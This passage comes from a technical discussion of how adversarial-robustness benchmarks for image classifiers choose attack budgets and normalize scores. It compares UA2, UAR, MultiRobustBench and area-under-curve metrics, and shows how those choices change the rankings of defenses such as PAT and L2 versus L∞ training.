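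Human accuracy, measured in a study of the same benchmark, could also serve as the reference. It doesn't depend on how well someone trained a network, and it won't go out of date when networks improve. Dividing by it would raise DINOv2's score from 27.7 to 30.4 and the L∞-trained ConvNeXt's from 22.3 to 24.6. The adjustment is small because people scored between 80.2 and 93.4 percent on all eight attacks, so no attack's weight would change by more than about 16 percent relative to another's. Human accuracy could therefore correct for images that an attack has spoiled, but not for the large differences in how well networks can learn to resist each attack.

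## Which range of budgets to test

Calibration identifies which strengths of fog and warping are equally hard for a model to handle, but a researcher still has to decide whether to test defenses on weak attacks, strong ones or both. For example, Kang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on L2 attacks, and it resisted weak warps from the Elastic attack but not strong ones. Testing it only at small Elastic budgets would have overstated its protection, while using only large budgets would have missed that protection.

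Leaving out budgets can also distort the comparison between attacks. In the earlier test, where Kang and colleagues deliberately left out some budgets, L1 looked stronger than L∞, L2 and JPEG, but the full results contradict this.

### From one budget to twenty

Many papers use a single budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found no rigorous justification for the common L∞ budget of 0.03, and notes that a network can be more robust than another at one budget and less robust at a different one. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran 15 attacks on 16 defenses and found that which of two defenses is better can depend on the budget or the number of search steps. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, changed the budget from the one used by RobustBench, a popular leaderboard, 17 CIFAR-10 defenses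 moved at least five places in the ranking under L2 attacks.

Other designs test several budgets or use the whole curve of accuracy against budget. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed measuring the area under that curve.

| Design | Budgets per attack | Spacing | Largest budget divided by smallest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
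| Kaufmann and colleagues, UA2 | 3 | uneven | 2.3 to 6, depending on the attack | one per level, with the medium level as the headline |
| Kang and colleagues, UAR | 6 | chosen from a doubling series | 32 for L∞, 256 for Gabor | sum of accuracies divided by sum of reference accuracies |
| Dai and colleagues, competitiveness ratio | 20 | even | 20 | mean or minimum of the ratios at each budget |
| Bouniot and colleagues, area under the curve | continuous | even | starts at zero | average accuracy over the range |

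Some attacks' budgets grow faster than others across the three levels of UA2. From medium to high, the L∞ and JPEG budgets double, but the Gabor budget grows by 50%. In the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, the Snow budget rises from 3 to 5 over the three levels and the Pixel budget from 1 to 10. A defense could therefore lose more accuracy between levels on Pixel than on Snow simply because the Pixel budget grew more.

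### The area under the accuracy curve

Bouniot and colleagues define the area under the accuracy curve, or AUAC, as

AUAC(f) = (1/ε_max) · ∫ Acc(f, ε) dε,

where the integral runs from 0 to ε_max and Acc(f, ε) is the accuracy of network f under attack at budget ε. There is an equivalent way to calculate it. Let dᵢ be the smallest budget at which the attack fools the network on image i, with dᵢ = 0 if the network is wrong without any attack. Then

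AUAC(f) = the average over all images of min(dᵢ, ε_max) / ε_max.

If ε_max is 16, an image that takes a budget of 4 to attack contributes 0.25. An image that survives up to 16 contributes 1, whether it would have failed at 17 or at 100.

With the second formula, the area also takes little computation for attacks that search for the smallest successful change, because one run per image gives the whole curve. For attacks with a fixed budget, Dong and colleagues find dᵢ by binary search. This works well only if the attack is reliable, because if it misses an adversarial example at one budget, the search moves on to larger budgets and records too large a value for dᵢ.

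The area depends on ε_max, though not on any single test budget. Bouniot and colleagues use L∞ budgets of 16/255 and 30/255. They consider changes above 16/255 visible and say that people would no longer recognize the object above 30/255. They support these limits with sample images rather than a human study. The limits look high, because in the labeling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, about 7 percent of CIFAR-10 test images were already invalid after attacks with a budget of 8/255.

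Setting the largest budget at 16 or 30 can change which network ranks higher. Bouniot and colleagues trained several versions of their defense, which penalizes a network for producing different outputs on clean and attacked images. A setting called σ controls how the penalty measures that difference. On CIFAR-10, the version with σ = 10 has the larger area up to 16, at 44.69 percent against 44.26 for σ = 1. Up to 30, σ = 1 is ahead, at 29.69 percent against 28.09. These figures imply that between budgets of 16 and 30, accuracy averages about 9 percent for σ = 10 and 13 percent for σ = 1. Guessing among ten classes would give 10 percent, so the ranking changes because of budgets at which neither network is much use.

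*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) objects that the area also depends on accuracy without an attack (clean accuracy), so comparing networks with different clean accuracy is unfair. If one network starts at 90 percent and another at 60, and both lose the same fraction of their accuracy at every budget, the first will have an area 1.5 times as large. Dividing by clean accuracy would make the two scores equal, but they would no longer reflect the second network's extra mistakes on ordinary images. It seems better to report clean accuracy next to the area.

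Scionis and colleagues propose a Defense Optimality Index, which measures how far a network's accuracy curve falls below the highest accuracy that any network in the pool reaches at each budget, over the whole range of budgets. The index needs no reference budget, but its value depends on the pool, since adding a network that does unusually well at large budgets would widen the gap for all the others.

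### Even steps or doublings

Averaging accuracy over evenly spaced budgets approximates the area under the curve of accuracy against ε on a linear scale. If each budget is double the last, the average instead approximates the area on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to weak attacks. For example, half of the six doubling budgets from 1 to 32 are 4 or less, compared with an eighth of the 32 whole-number budgets in that range.

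In Kang and colleagues' reference accuracies, networks trained against L∞ average 60.5 percent over six budgets, each double the last. If we interpolate linearly between those budgets, starting from 87 percent at a budget of zero, the average over evenly spaced budgets up to 32 is only about 46 percent. For Fog, the same change lowers the average from 74.9 to about 69 percent. Changing only the spacing of the budgets therefore widens the gap between the two attacks from 14 to 23 points.

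The spacing of the tested budgets can also favor one defense over another. Bouniot and colleagues compare versions of their defense with σ = 1 and σ = 100 on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. At a budget of 2, the σ = 1 version has 42.46 percent accuracy and the σ = 100 version has 47.09 percent. At a budget of 8, they have 28.77 and 24.02 percent. Both average 35.6 percent over these two budgets. The curves cross at a budget of about 5, so a test at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would put three of its five budgets where σ = 100 is ahead. A test at every even budget from 2 to 16 would put only two of its eight there.

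Dai and colleagues space their budgets evenly, so most are larger than the ones defenses usually train on. Their L2 budgets go up to 2.5 in steps of 0.125, and 16 of the 20 exceed 0.5. Of the 20 L∞ budgets, 14 exceed 8/255. Their average therefore reflects how defenses perform against unusually strong pixel attacks more than how they perform at the budgets used in most papers.

Neither spacing is inherently correct, because the unit of ε is arbitrary. If a fog attack's designer had defined the budget as the square of the current one, evenly spaced budgets would produce different fog strengths. Kang and colleagues partly avoid this by choosing six budgets per attack that match the L∞ budgets in difficulty. Their weighting still favors weak attacks, but to a similar degree for each attack type whose budgets match well.

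Some conclusions hold however the budgets are spaced. If one network is more accurate than another at every budget, no choice of weights can reverse their order. Kang and colleagues used this kind of argument in their earlier paper, which found that training on Elastic attacks with budgets of 4 or more generally raised accuracy against strong Elastic attacks and lowered it against all the other attacks. The loss appeared across the other attacks' budgets, so the spacing of those budgets could not explain it. When two networks' accuracy curves cross, the budget at which they cross is more useful than either network's average.

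### Budgets that hide differences

A budget is of little use for comparing networks if they all score close to their clean accuracy or close to zero. In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, an ordinary ResNet-50, two large ConvNeXt-V2 networks and a Swin network all have 0.0 percent accuracy under an L∞ attack of 4/255. Their UA2 scores range from 1.6 to 19.2, so they differ a good deal under other attacks. A smaller L∞ budget might also separate them.

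Reducing the budget may not weaken every attack much. Under Kaleidoscope at the medium level, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 0.0 percent, an L2-trained one 0.3 and an L∞-trained one 0.7. When Kaufmann and colleagues set the adjustable values at random instead of optimizing them, the ordinary ResNet-50 was still right on only 6.3 percent of a sample of 1,000 images, compared with 74.8 percent under random Snow. Most of the damage from Kaleidoscope therefore seems to come from covering the picture with polygons rather than from optimizing their values, so a smaller limit on those values might leave much of it in place.

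Whether a budget is too weak depends on which networks a researcher compares. An L∞ budget of 1, for example, is useless for ranking good defenses but very effective at exposing a network with no defense. Kang and colleagues' best L∞-trained network has 84.6 percent accuracy at this budget, only about 2 points below an ordinary network's accuracy on clean images. The ordinary network can have at most about 26 percent accuracy at this budget, because its UAR of 7.3 against L∞ means that its accuracies at all six budgets add up to about 26 points.

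Adding uninformative budgets to an average shrinks real differences between networks. Suppose one network beats another by 12 points at three budgets and ties it at all the others. Its average is 6 points higher if there are six budgets and 1.8 points higher if there are twenty. The two networks keep the same order on that attack, but with twenty budgets the attack has less influence on an average over several attacks, so the overall order could change.

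*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* avoids saturation by choosing budgets separately for each robust network, so that the attack succeeds on some images but not nearly all. The resulting L1 budgets on CIFAR-10 are 4 and 12 for two of the networks and 2 and 4 for a third. On ImageNet, they are 20 and 255. This suits the paper's study of how attacks work on each network, but scores at two networks' larger budgets can't be used to compare the networks when those budgets differ, so the paper never pools these results across networks.

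### The stability constant

With 180 combinations of attack and budget, Dai and colleagues can also check whether a defense fails abruptly when it meets an unfamiliar attack of familiar difficulty. They measure difficulty by s(P), the error of ResNet-18 networks trained on attack P. The stability constant of a defense h is

L_α(h) = max |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|.

The maximum is over pairs of attacks, P₁ and P₂, whose difficulties differ by at most α, which is 3 percentage points. P₁ belongs to K_learner, the set of attacks available to the defender, and P₂ is any other attack in the test. For a defense trained on L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, K_learner contains L2 attacks with budgets of 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, along with the case of no attack.

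Suppose specialists have 30 percent error under an L2 attack and 32 percent under a warp, while a defense trained on L2 is right on 68 percent of the L2 images and 18 percent of the warped ones. The defense's accuracy differs by 50 points and the specialists' error by 2, so the ratio for this pair is 50/2 = 25. A ratio of 1 would mean that both differ by the same amount. A large constant means that at least one attack affects the defense very differently from another attack of almost the same difficulty in K_learner.

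The published constants for adversarially trained defenses range from 457.71 to 5,823. Accuracy can't change by more than 100 points, so a constant of 5,823 requires two attacks whose difficulties differ by less than 0.018 points, or fewer than two of the 10,000 test images. Retraining the specialists would probably change the difficulties by more than this, so the constant could change severalfold even if the defense stayed the same.

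More budgets also tend to produce larger constants, because they create more pairs, some of which will be almost tied in difficulty. K_learner has 21 entries for the defenses trained on LPIPS attacks and five for those trained on L2 attacks. The constants for the LPIPS-trained defenses are 4,947 and 5,823, while those for the L2-trained defenses range from 457.71 to 1,110. Dai and colleagues advise comparing only defenses trained on the same attacks.

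The constants are more informative within such a group. All four L2 values are consistent with a difficulty gap of 0.07 points, which would make the largest accuracy differences about 32, 63, 66 and 78 points. The network with the 32-point difference was trained with a million extra synthetic images, and the one with the 78-point difference was trained with ordinary adversarial training. Reporting the largest accuracy difference between attacks within 3 points of each other in difficulty would give much the same information without dividing by a tiny number.

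### A crossing caused by a weak attack

In Kaufmann and colleagues' results for DINOv2 on ImageNet-100, the winner under plain PGD again appears to depend on the budget. The L∞-trained ResNet-50 leads at a budget of 2/255 but trails at 8/255. The table gives the ResNet-50's lead in percentage points under three searches. APGD-CE is an improved version of PGD, and APGD-T tries to produce particular wrong labels.

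| Search | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 22.2 | 6.0 | −22.0 |
| APGD-CE | 44.4 | 27.9 | 0.2 |
| APGD-CE and APGD-T | 64.1 | 44.6 | 13.6 |

With APGD-CE alone, the accuracy curves for DINOv2 and the ResNet-50 barely meet at 8/255. Both searches together reduce DINOv2's accuracy to zero, and the ResNet-50 is clearly more accurate at every budget, so the apparent crossing came from a weak attack, not the choice of budget.

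Averaging over budgets would not have corrected this. Under plain PGD, the ResNet-50 and DINOv2 look close, averaging 42.0 and 39.9 percent over the three budgets, but the stronger searches give 40.8 and 0.0. An area under the curve can mislead in the same way. On CIFAR-100, Bouniot and colleagues' defense beats a rival, ATDA, by 29.69 to 28.59 percent under PGD but loses 27.80 to 30.15 under another attack. Scionis and colleagues address this by running many attacks and keeping, for each image, the smallest successful change that any of them finds.

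DINOv2's curve was flat enough to be a warning in itself. When the budget quadrupled, its accuracy under plain PGD fell by less than 5 points, while the ResNet-50's fell by almost 49. On the full ImageNet, DINOv2's curve was just as flat, falling from 16.7 to 14.4 percent, but the ResNet-50 was more accurate at all three budgets, so a researcher who looked only for crossings would have missed the problem.

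*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero, and says that if an attack with no limit on its budget fails, it was probably applied incorrectly. For L∞ attacks, a budget of 128/255 is enough for this check, because it lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform gray. A classifier has to give all these gray images the same label, so it can be right on only 1 percent of ImageNet-100. If a network still scores well above 1 percent at that budget, the attack's search for adversarial images has failed.

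## How the calibration changes which defenses appear to generalize

Benchmarks that rank defenses differently usually also differ in attacks, networks and training data, so calibration is rarely the only cause. But some defenses appear in several benchmarks, occasionally as the same trained network, which lets readers check which conclusions depend on the benchmark. L2 training beats L∞ training under nearly every published score, though one attack accounts for much of its lead. PAT, which trains on attacks with an LPIPS budget, ranks anywhere from first to sixth.

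### L2 training against L∞ training

The first row below comes from Kang and colleagues, the second from Laidlaw and colleagues, the UA2 rows from Kaufmann and colleagues, and the last from Dai and colleagues.

| Score | Dataset | L2 training | L∞ training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best mUAR, budgets matched by reference accuracy | ImageNet-100 | 50.7 | 42.3 |
| Mean accuracy on unseen attacks, budgets set by perceptibility | ImageNet-100 | 31.5 | 11.3 |
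| UA2 | ImageNet | 13.9 | 10.0 |
| UA2 | ImageNet-100 | 25.0 | 17.5 |
| UA2 | CIFAR-10 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
| UA2, with generated training images | CIFAR-10 | 51.2 | 51.5 |
| Average competitiveness ratio | CIFAR-10 | 2nd place | 7th place |

The last row is one of the better-controlled comparisons because both networks are wide ResNets (WRN-28-10) trained with the same data augmentation method, and they differ mainly in the attack used for training.

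In the other rows, one network may have trained on harder attacks than the other. The ATA values show which L∞ and L2 budgets are about equally hard on ImageNet-100, so the next table compares networks trained at those budgets. The L2 figures are interpolated from Kang and colleagues' results, with the budget on a logarithmic scale.

| L∞ training budget | Clean accuracy | mUAR | Matching L2 budget | Clean accuracy | mUAR |
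|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.5% | 36.9 | 385 | 85.5% | 35.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 42.3 | 840 | 83.5% | 43.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 42.2 | 1,600 | 80.0% | 48.4 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 37.5 | 3,360 | 72.7% | 50.6 |

L∞ and L2 training reduce clean accuracy by about the same amount at matching budgets, and at the two smaller budgets they generalize about equally well. L2 training generalizes better only when the training attacks are strong. The UA2 results on ImageNet follow the same pattern. Networks trained with an L∞ budget of 2/255 and an L2 budget of 1 both have 69.1 percent clean accuracy and a UA2 of 6.4. With an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L2 budget of 3, their clean accuracies are 63.9 and 62.8 percent, but the L∞ network has a UA2 of 7.9 and the L2 network has a UA2 of 12.2.

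Kang and colleagues trained networks on whichever of the two attacks did more damage to each image. This took twice the compute of L2 training and raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9.

### How much of the lead comes from JPEG

The individual UA2 accuracies on ImageNet, in percent, show where L2 training gains its advantage. The ConvNeXt networks in the last two columns are larger and newer than the ResNet-50s.

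| Attack | ResNet-50, L∞ | ResNet-50, L2 | ConvNeXt-V2-large, undefended | ConvNeXt-base, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 6.9 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 39.0 |
| Elastic | 11.8 | 11.9 | 39.1 | 23.8 |
| Wood | 23.9 | 19.4 | 34.4 | 47.9 |
| Glitch | 14.4 | 12.2 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 2.5 |
| Pixel | 5.2 | 9.7 | 15.5 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 15.6 | 15.4 | 4.0 | 30.2 |
| Gabor | 1.2 | 2.5 | 23.1 | 12.8 |
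| Mean (UA2) | 10.0 | 13.9 | 19.2 | 22.3 |

Without JPEG, the L2-trained ResNet-50 averages 10.2 percent and the L∞-trained one 10.4, so the L2-trained model's lead comes entirely from that attack. One possible reason is that the frequency transform in JPEG roughly preserves L2 distance but not L∞ distance. Small changes to many frequencies can add up to a large change in a few color values, a kind of change that L2 training includes but L∞ training doesn't.

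JPEG has less effect on the results of Laidlaw and colleagues, but it still increases the L2-trained network's lead over the L∞-trained one. Three of their ImageNet-100 attacks were new to both networks. The L2-trained network's accuracy is 45.8 points higher on JPEG and 18.2 higher on StAdv, but 6.3 lower on ReColorAdv. Without JPEG, it averages 27.0 percent and the L∞-trained network averages 21.1. On CIFAR-10, where they didn't use JPEG, the L2-trained network averages 30.7 percent on StAdv and ReColorAdv, and the ordinary L∞-trained network averages 29.7. An L∞ network trained with TRADES has a higher average than both, at 34.9 percent.

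Kang and colleagues' mUAR is a mean over six attacks, one of which is JPEG. A lead of 8.4 points in the mean is about 50 points summed over the six attacks, and JPEG alone could in principle account for all of them. L2 training therefore ranks above L∞ training across calibrations partly because all of the ImageNet test suites contain JPEG. A researcher who expects warps or overlays has less reason to prefer L2 training.

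Generated training images also remove the advantage. When Kaufmann and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on a set of generated images 1,000 times larger than the original dataset, L∞ training scored 0.3 points higher. They also halved both training budgets, so the extra data may not be the only cause.

Another of their CIFAR-10 tables reverses the order, with a UA2 of 21.4 for L2 training at a budget of 2 and 39.8 for L∞ training at 8/255. That L2 network has 95.5 percent clean accuracy, almost the same as the undefended network's 95.8. Training at so large a budget should have lowered clean accuracy much more, so either the listed budget is wrong or the training had little effect. Readers could not notice this without the clean accuracies.

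### Stronger L∞ training

Raising the L∞ training budget from 4 to 16 increases UAR against L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowers mUAR from 42.3 to 37.5. A researcher who tested only L∞ attacks would choose the network that does worse on held-out attacks. Kang and colleagues conclude that the stronger training fits the network to L∞ distortions and makes it generalize less well to others.

Some of the decline may come from lost clean accuracy, because UAR gives most of its weight to weak attacks, under which a network's accuracy stays close to its clean accuracy. Between these budgets, clean accuracy falls from 83.9 to 74.5 percent, a relative drop of 11 percent, and mUAR drops by the same proportion. But L2 training loses clean accuracy at a similar rate while its mUAR rises. When the L∞ training budget doubles again to 32, mUAR falls to 31.8, 25 percent below its value at 4, while clean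 accuracy is only 16 percent lower.

UA2, by contrast, rises on ImageNet from 6.4 to 7.9 to 10.0 as the L∞ training budget goes from 2/255 to 4/255 to 8/255. mUAR falls clearly at 16/255, but Kaufmann and colleagues report no network trained at that budget, so their results don't contradict the decline. The two measures do differ between 4/255 and 8/255, where mUAR stays flat.

### PAT's lead at similar perceptibility

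Laidlaw and colleagues report that on ImageNet-100, self-bounded PAT has a mean accuracy of 46.4 percent on unseen attacks, compared with 31.5 percent for L2 training. The two averages cover different attacks. PAT's average leaves out LPA because PAT trains on a version of that attack. The L2 average matches the published figures only if it includes LPA, on which the L2-trained network scores 0.5 percent.

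The next table uses the four attacks that were new to both kinds of network. The percentages in the column headings show how often people noticed each attack.

| Training | L∞ (11%) | JPEG (16%) | StAdv (17%) | ReColorAdv (42%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 46.1% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 39.2% |
| PAT, AlexNet distances | 46.8% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 45.6% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 45.0% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 48.6% |

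PAT still leads, but by 9.4 points instead of 14.9. Leaving out ReColorAdv, which people noticed far more often than the other attacks, reduces the lead to 7.9 points and makes the match in perceptibility much closer.

Self-bounded PAT's lead over L2 training comes entirely from the warping attack, StAdv, and the recoloring attack, ReColorAdv. It is 21.2 points ahead on average over those two and 2.4 points behind over L∞ and JPEG. It therefore has the higher weighted average whenever StAdv and ReColorAdv, counted equally, together have more than about a tenth of the weight. A benchmark with only pixel and compression attacks would rank L2 training first.

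PAT scores 26.2 on UA2, and L2 training scores 25.0. Repeating the attacks with different random seeds changes UA2 by only about 0.1 points on ImageNet, so the 1.2-point lead is probably not due to randomness in the attacks. Retraining either network might change it, however, and Kaufmann and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. Their main text gives the best baseline score in this comparison as 22.6, while their results table gives 25.0.

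Two differences could explain why PAT's lead is so much smaller here. Only one of UA2's eight attacks is a warp and none is a smooth recoloring, so UA2 gives little weight to PAT's strengths. The L2 baseline is also probably stronger. Kaufmann and colleagues picked the best L2-trained network they had, which used a training budget of 4,800 on the 0-to-255 scale. Its clean accuracy is 71.6 percent, compared with 75.3 percent for the L2-trained network in the earlier study, which suggests it was trained harder.

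### The same PAT network in sixth place

On CIFAR-10, the PAT network trained with AlexNet distances has the highest mean accuracy in Laidlaw and colleagues' table. Dai and colleagues tested a publicly released PAT network with the same clean accuracy, 71.6 percent, so it is almost certainly the same one. In their evaluation, it ranks sixth of 16 on the average competitiveness ratio and second on the worst-case ratio.

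The top three on the average ratio are all wide ResNets:

- A network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks with a learned noise generator and extra data scores 67.76.
- A network trained on L2 attacks with a million synthetic images scores 65.44.
- A network trained like the first but without the extra data scores 63.54.

PAT's network is a ResNet-50 trained without extra data. The gap between the first and third networks suggests that extra data can add about 4 points. The effect of architecture is less clear. When Dai and colleagues trained ResNets of four sizes with PAT, the two smaller ones generally had higher ratios than the two larger ones, so size alone may not help. They did not train a wide ResNet with PAT.

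Prior exposure to the test attacks doesn't explain PAT's position. The benchmark counts 181 cases, including one with no attack. PAT's training covers 21 of them, compared with 16 for the networks trained on three norms and 5 for the L2-trained network. But 60 of the 181 cases use the three pixel norms, many at larger budgets than those used in training, and a network trained on all three norms has an obvious advantage there. Users can leave out the pixel norms when recalculating scores on the website, but this doesn't change the official ranking.

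A comparison with manifold regularization better isolates the effect of the test. This defense uses no adversarial examples and instead penalizes a network when random changes to the image alter its internal activation pattern. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a manifold-regularized network with 72.1 percent clean accuracy, and Dai and colleagues list one with 72.14 percent, so the two studies again appear to use the same network.

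| Test | PAT, AlexNet distances | Manifold regularization |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 28.7% | 36.8% |
| L2 | 33.3% | 43.4% |
| StAdv | 64.5% | 28.4% |
| ReColorAdv | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Mean of these four | 48.5% | 42.9% |
| Place on average competitiveness ratio | 6th | 4th or 5th |
| Place on worst-case competitiveness ratio | 2nd | 3rd |

The networks swap places on the average ratio with no change in architecture or data. The mix of attacks and budgets probably causes this. Pixel norms make up a third of the attack settings in MultiRobustBench, and PAT is weaker against them. Dividing by reference accuracy does not explain the swap by itself, because PAT stays ahead if we divide Laidlaw and colleagues' four accuracies by those of specialists.

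With a million synthetic images, PAT reached an average ratio of 69.14, only 1.38 points above first place, but Dai and colleagues measured it with pixel attacks that use less compute. Pixel attacks supply 60 of the 181 cases, so the lead would disappear if using these attacks raised the ratios on those cases by an average of 4.2 points. That is plausible, because Kaufmann and colleagues' L∞-trained ResNet-50 lost 5.1 points of raw accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 when they replaced plain PGD with a stronger search. So PAT with extra data is competitive with the best defenses, but this result doesn't establish that it beats them.

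Some findings about these defenses are more stable. Variation regularization, which penalizes a network for giving different outputs to different attacked versions of an image, improves PAT under three scores. It raises UA2 on ImageNet-100 from 26.2 to 29.5 and the worst-case ratio on CIFAR-10 from 3.04 to 3.30, and it raises PAT's rank on the average ratio by at least one place. On ImageNet-100, it also lowers clean accuracy by 5.6 points.

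The learned noise generator also does well under two calibrations. It ranks first on the average ratio, and its UA2 on CIFAR-10 is 51.1, compared with 39.8 for the L∞-trained network in the same table. None of the eight UA2 attacks belongs to the pixel-norm families it trained on. Its clean accuracy of 88.9 percent matches the leaderboard network trained with extra data, so part of the gain may come from extra data.

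### Undefended networks that beat defended ones

The undefended ConvNeXt-V2-large gets every image wrong under an L∞ attack of 4/255, yet its UA2 of 19.2 is almost twice that of the L∞-trained ResNet-50. This comparison mixes the effect of adversarial training with nearly a decade of progress in network design and pretraining. Within similar designs, adversarial training still helps a lot, raising a ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6 to 10.0. An undefended ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters scores 9.7, while the L∞-trained ConvNeXt-base, of about the same size, scores 22.3.

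Small budgets could favor undefended networks. With no attack, the undefended ConvNeXt-V2-large classifies 87.3 percent of images correctly, compared with 54.5 percent for the L∞-trained ResNet-50, so it would also lead under any sufficiently weak attack. At the medium UA2 budgets, the ConvNeXt is ahead on six attacks and behind on JPEG and Snow. Larger budgets might change this ranking, particularly for Elastic, where the ConvNeXt's accuracy is still 39.1 percent.

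But budgets don't seem to be the whole explanation. Kang and colleagues tested eight networks without adversarial training, including one pretrained on about a billion images. Their mUAR scores run from 12.0 to 23.2, while every L∞-trained network scores between 30.7 and 42.3. UAR gives extra weight to weak attacks, so if small budgets were enough to put undefended networks ahead, it should have favored them. The undefended networks also had the advantage of training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the adversarially trained ones used only 100. But the undefended networks were older designs, and only four of the six mUAR attacks also appear in UA2.

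The type of attack also matters. Kaufmann and colleagues applied Kaleidoscope with random values to 1,000 images. An undefended ConvNeXt-V2-tiny kept 60.7 percent accuracy, while an L∞-trained Swin-small, another modern design, fell to 10.2 percent. Adversarial training had apparently not made the Swin network robust to polygons covering the picture. With optimized values, the two networks scored 3.5 and 5.1 percent, so the undefended network tolerated random clutter better but lost that advantage under a deliberate attack. Over all eight optimized attacks, the Swin network was ahead, 21.4 percent to 12.2 percent.

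The larger undefended networks keep more accuracy under optimized attacks, which may be because they are more robust or because the search failed to find distortions that fool them. A stronger search eliminated DINOv2's accuracy under L∞ attacks, but Kaufmann and colleagues report no similar check for the eight UA2 attacks. Until someone runs one, the high UA2 scores of undefended networks are best treated as upper bounds on their robustness.

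### When dividing by a reference changes the order

We can rescore Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results to see how much normalization matters. The plain mean below covers accuracy under L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv, including any attack the network trained on. The next column divides each accuracy by that of a network trained on that attack, then averages the four ratios. The last column does the same, but for StAdv and ReColorAdv it divides by the accuracy of stronger networks, which trained on those attacks with twice the budget.

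| Training | Plain mean | Mean ratio × 100, original references | Mean ratio × 100, stronger references |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, AlexNet distances | 48.5 | 87.9 | 74.0 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 45.6 | 82.5 | 70.8 |
| Manifold regularization | 42.9 | 78.9 | 70.2 |
| All four attacks, average loss | 41.2 | 75.4 | 67.7 |
| All four attacks, largest loss | 40.0 | 72.2 | 61.8 |
| L2 | 37.2 | 69.3 | 64.2 |
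| L∞, TRADES | 36.4 | 66.5 | 60.7 |
| L∞ | 31.9 | 58.2 | 53.4 |

Dividing by the original references changes the scores a lot but leaves all eight defenses in the same order. With the stronger references, L2 training overtakes training on the largest of the four losses, because the stronger specialists reduce the weight of StAdv and ReColorAdv, the attacks on which the largest-loss network had its advantage.

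To see when such a reversal can happen, suppose the references reach 80 percent accuracy on one attack and 20 percent on another.

| | First attack | Second attack | Plain mean | Mean ratio × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 20% | 50 | 100 |
| Defense A | 60% | 5% | 32.5 | 50 |
| Defense B | 40% | 15% | 27.5 | 62.5 |

Defense A wins on the plain mean and loses on the mean of ratios. In general, let A lead by g points on the attack with reference accuracy R, and let B lead by h points on the attack with the lower reference accuracy r. A wins the plain mean if g > h, and B wins the mean of ratios if h/r > g/R. The order therefore reverses when

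1 < g/h < R/r.

In the example, g/h is 2 and R/r is 4. The original CIFAR-10 references lie between 47.8 and 65.0 percent, so R/r is at most 1.36. With two attacks, only defenses with leads of similar size could then switch places. Division matters much more when a test suite includes both attacks that specialists resist well and attacks that defeat them. The ranking then depends on whether the low reference accuracy reflects a hard attack or poor training.

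If we instead add the accuracies and divide by the sum of the references, A scores 65 and B scores 55. This method always ranks defenses in the same order as the plain mean, because every defense has the same denominator. mUAR can rank them differently because it divides separately for each attack before averaging over attacks.

### What a paper needs to report

A reader can apply a different calibration to a published defense only if the paper gives more than the final score. Even a correctly reported score can be misread. The best defense in MultiRobustBench has a worst-case competitiveness ratio of 3.30, which Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe as 3.3 percent robustness against the worst attack. The ratio gives the defense's accuracy as a percentage of a reference accuracy, so if the reference reached 60 percent on that attack, the defense's accuracy was only about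 2 percent. The MultiRobustBench website adds to the confusion by using the symbol for the average ratio for the worst-case ratio too. The site's two rankings cover only CIFAR-10, so papers on defenses developed for larger images need to report results that others can rescore without the site.

To make rescoring possible, a paper should report:

- The raw accuracy for every attack at every budget, as numbers. Kaufmann and colleagues give their low- and high-budget results as charts, so readers can only estimate them.
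- The accuracy on unaltered images, which helps reveal both weak training and tests that mostly measure clean accuracy.
- The exact attack, including the code version, image size, pixel scale, norm, number of steps, step size and whether the attacker needs a particular wrong label.
- The architecture, training data and training budget, along with every attack used in training or in choosing the final network.
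- The accuracy of each reference model and how it was trained, if the score uses division.
- The attacks included in each average. Two averages with the same name may cover different attacks, as in the comparison between PAT and L2 training.

The details of the attack affect measured accuracy even when the budget looks the same. Kang and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues both trained ResNet-50s against L2 attacks on ImageNet-100 and tested them at a budget of 1,200, but the first group reports 72.6 percent accuracy and the second reports 41.0 percent. The first group's attack had to produce a particular wrong label, while any wrong label would do for the second group's. The first group's figure is also the best result from several networks.

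Results for individual images are even more useful than averages. Laidlaw and colleagues also report union accuracy, the share of images on which a network withstands all five of their ImageNet-100 attacks. It is 32.5 percent for self-bounded PAT, 12.3 percent for L2 training and 0.5 percent for L∞ training. The separate accuracies against each attack don't determine these figures. For the L2-trained network, they imply only that union accuracy lies between 0 and 22.8 percent, depending on how often the attacks succeed on the same images.

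A paper could include the smallest budget at which each attack succeeded on each test image. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and nine attacks, that is 90,000 numbers. With 20 budgets, each number fits in one byte, so the data would take about 90 kilobytes. Readers could then calculate accuracy at each tested budget, against the union of any set of attacks, or averaged over any range of budgets. They could also leave out images that people can no longer recognize.

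Rescoring by perceptibility or recognizability also requires the attacked images, because how noticeable an attack is depends on the network it targets. Laidlaw and colleagues released the image pairs from their study along with participants' answers, so other researchers can test a new computed distance without recruiting anyone. But to measure how visible attacks on a new defense are, they need images from attacks on that defense.
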